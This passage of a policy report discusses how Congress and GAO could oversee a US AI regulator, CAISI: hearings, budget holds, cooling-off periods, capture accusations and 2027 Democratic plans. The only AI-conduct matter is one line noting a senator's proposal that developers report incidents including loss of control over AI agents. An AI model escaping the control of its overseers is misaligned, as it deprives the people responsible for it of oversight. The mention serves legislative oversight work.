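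GAO can also ask Congress to intervene. In October 2026 it suggested that lawmakers consider directing the Pentagon to carry out two earlier AI recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*: to specify which organizations handle particular AI collaboration duties, and to give someone a timeline for identifying the department's AI workforce. Congress can be slow too. In April 2026, 277 of GAO's requests to Congress were open, although nearly 80% of the more than 1,150 it has made since 2000 have closed.

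### What Congress can do

A hearing is usually the quickest response, because a committee can hold one without passing a law. Members can question the auditors and the regulator's head about the same case file on the same day. Congress uses this option less often than GAO expects. GAO reports that its senior officials testified 47 times in fiscal year 2026, against a target of 90.

A subpoena can obtain records that GAO can't, especially a developer's internal emails about the regulator. Officials are harder to compel than companies, because they may claim executive privilege and because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone Congress holds in contempt. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and didn't get his testimony until June 2021, after the Congress that issued the subpoena had ended.

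Congress can withhold part of an agency's money until the agency carries out a recommendation. This could easily backfire with a regulator as small as CAISI. Withholding $1.5 million, or 10% of a $15 million budget, might leave CAISI with several fewer testers, which a developer would welcome. If the Secretary's office softened the decisions, Congress should withhold money from that office instead. Congress can also attach instructions to bills that a President finds hard to veto. GAO says the 2026 defense act contained more than 60 directives consistent with its work, and that year's spending bills contained more than 30 provisions informed by it.

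Congress has less control over appointments. It can remove an official only by impeachment, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't mention a Senate vote on the Under Secretary. If Congress required a vote, senators could ask nominees about their ties to developers and make them promise to act on GAO's findings. But a long confirmation fight would leave an acting official in charge, who would have less standing to resist a developer or the White House.

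Congress can amend the law to remove the discretion that an official misused. For example, it could delete the clause that would let the Under Secretary accept a developer's own "reasonable schedule" for reporting internal risks. Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act by a simple majority in each chamber, subject to the President's veto. GAO issues opinions on whether an agency's action counts as a rule under that act, so Congress may be able to cancel guidance as well. After a cancellation, the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again without a new law, which is a serious drawback if the rule was mostly sound.

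Expiry dates make Congress look at a law again, but they can also end oversight by accident. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* describes an audit of 21 agencies, none of which had fully met the data center requirements that applied to it. GAO made no recommendations to them because the requirements had expired on September 30, 2026, seven weeks before it published the report. A safety law with an expiry date would let developers escape its requirements by delaying its renewal. Putting the expiry date on concessions to the industry would be safer. For example, if every increase in a size threshold lapsed after three years, the regulator would have to justify it again.

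### Matching the remedy to the finding

When the cause is unclear, Congress should prefer remedies that would help under more than one explanation. Requiring the regulator to explain in writing why it softened a finding is useful whether it is captured or short of staff, but cutting its budget would make a staff shortage worse.

| Finding | Remedy | Cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing employment data | Ask departing staff for their next employer, and review their work if it is a developer | A few hours for most departures, more for a review | Some people refuse to answer or resent the suspicion |
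| Concentrated contact with industry | Publish a log of meetings, and consult critics and smaller firms before major decisions | Staff time, and grants to groups that can't afford to take part | Conversations move to channels that nobody logs |
| Dependence on company expertise | Hire more testers at higher pay and buy computing power | Probably tens of millions of dollars a year | More of the staff come from developers |
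| Softened decisions | Record why managers changed a finding, and let staff appeal to someone outside the team | Slower decisions | Staff propose fewer findings, to avoid the paperwork |
| Control by political appointees | Put instructions in writing, and notify Congress when an appointee overrules staff on safety | Slower action in an emergency | Elected leaders find it harder to correct staff who are wrong or captured |

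An AI regulator could review departing employees' work using most of OCC's revised procedure, which GAO accepted. The procedure sets a time frame for the review, lists the questions to ask and specifies what supervisors should do about a bad result.

A regulator whose outside contact is mostly with developers would do better to have someone with no stake in the answer assess a developer's main technical claim. Capping meetings would be a poor solution because the regulator needs the developers' information. Independent assessment is difficult when the claim is secret, so the regulator may have to use testers from a national laboratory.

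Independence from company expertise is the most expensive item. If an experienced engineer costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, 40 of them cost $16 million, more than CAISI's operating budget. Many would also come from developers, so hiring them would reduce one capture risk but increase another. This still seems a good trade, because an agency can recuse engineers from their former employers' cases, but ethics rules can't make up for being unable to tell whether a developer's test was any good.

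When managers have softened decisions, better records protect only future cases. The regulator should also have people who took no part in the original decisions review the ones that concern models still in use. Afterward, GAO should check how many findings staff propose, as well as the share that managers drop. Suppose managers dropped 20 of 50 proposed findings before a new record-keeping rule and 2 of 15 after it. The share dropped would fall from 40% to 13%, but the regulator would issue only 13 findings instead of 30.

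Political control is the hardest of these to fix, because voters are entitled to a government that sets policy. Congress could protect the regulator's head from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to do that since 2020. A more modest reform would require appointees to put their instructions in writing, which would leave the decision with them. A later auditor could then at least tell whether a lenient decision came from CAISI's testers or from officials above them.

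### Cooling-off periods and scarce experts

Federal law permanently bans former officials from representing a company before the government on a specific case they handled personally. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule generally stops them from taking a job with the company, so legislators who find a revolving door often propose a ban on employment.

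A long ban would be very expensive for AI engineers. Suppose an engineer could earn $200,000 a year at the regulator or in other work, and $1 million at a developer. A one-year ban after two years of service would cost the engineer $800,000, or $400,000 for each year at the regulator. The regulator would have to triple the salary to make up for it. With a two-year ban, it would have to pay $1 million a year, as much as the developer. These figures are invented. Some people will accept lower pay for public service, but a regulator that relied on such people would have few candidates.

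Congress could instead match the ban to the official's power over the outcome. A paid one-year employment ban for the few managers who decide whether to report a flaw would cost far less than one for everyone. Testers could change jobs after a review of their recent work, but couldn't contact former colleagues about the new employer's cases. If a senior tester's opinion usually settled whether to report a flaw, a ban limited to managers would miss that tester, so the agency should base the ban on who made the decisions, whatever their job titles.

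### Capture as a political weapon

"Regulatory capture" is a convenient accusation because it can discredit a rule without anyone arguing about whether the rule is good. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics of the administration accuse the industry of capturing the White House. Either side could be right about a particular decision, but they want opposite remedies, and each has a reason to announce its conclusion before an audit.

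Legislators can also be under the industry's influence when they discipline a regulator. In 1980, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had angered several industries, Congress gave itself a veto over the agency's rules. Two years later it vetoed a rule requiring used-car dealers to disclose major defects they knew about. The dealers had given heavily to members' campaigns. The Supreme Court struck down vetoes of this kind in 1983, but the FTC left the defect requirement out of the rule it issued in 1984. A committee could put similar pressure on a strict AI regulator while claiming to protect it from capture. One check is to ask whether the proposed remedy would fix the fault GAO found. If GAO found missing records, for example, cutting the testing budget would help the developers without fixing the records.

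Bipartisan requests make an audit harder to dismiss as partisan. FedScoop's *Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* covers an audit requested by six senators, including the Republican Chuck Grassley and the independent Bernie Sanders. Website accessibility is a much less divisive subject than AI oversight, however. AI companies also give money to both parties, so a bipartisan request may still reflect industry influence.

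GAO could therefore publish its criteria, its way of choosing cases and its definition of a "softened" finding before it opens the files, so that nobody can adjust them later to get a preferred answer. The regulator's full reply should appear in the report, as OCC's did, and any developer the report criticizes should have a chance to correct the facts. Outside specialists could also re-examine a random sample of GAO's judgments. US auditing standards already require an outside review of each audit organization every three years, but that covers its quality controls more than the conclusions of any one audit. According to FedScoop's *White House taps Eric Ueland, deputy to Russell Vought, as GAO nominee*, the White House has nominated Ueland, a deputy to budget director Russell Vought, to run GAO. A check on the conclusions would matter more if the Senate confirmed him.

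### What Democrats have said about 2027

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will take over Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to issue subpoenas and investigate the administration without Republican help. But Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law that President Trump opposes, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

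House Democrats have already begun the investigation closest to a capture inquiry, a probe into Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Nvidia. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times account of a Commerce Department inquiry into suspected chip smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce agents worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. The timing is suspicious, but sending a smuggling case to prosecutors can also be a way of taking it more seriously. Investigators would need the agents' files and the lawyers' messages to know why the case was moved.

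Other plans are less definite. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Democrats and outside groups have also signaled that they will look at how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Senator Ed Markey wrote that Democrats would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". A regulator reading this would expect many demands but wouldn't know what the committees want to find out. The Nvidia inquiries mostly concern chip exports and conflicts of interest, so they could finish without anyone examining a decision by CAISI.

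The legislative plans are still proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists many of them:

- Senator Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, wants a process led by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to test and verify models.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report safety and security incidents promptly, including the loss of control over AI agents.
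- Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks.
- Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed proposes an independent AI safety agency.

An independent agency would separate safety oversight from the Commerce Department's job of promoting business, though developers could still try to capture the agency. Warner's plan would use an existing agency, which could start sooner but would leave the conflict between oversight and promotion in place.

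Democrats also haven't settled who would oversee the regulator. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers haven't decided whether to create a Senate committee for AI. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, hasn't ruled out a select panel, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. If several committees share the subject, each could leave GAO's open recommendations to the others. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, could draft a bipartisan audit request, but a committee's leaders would need to sign the request for it to get priority at GAO.
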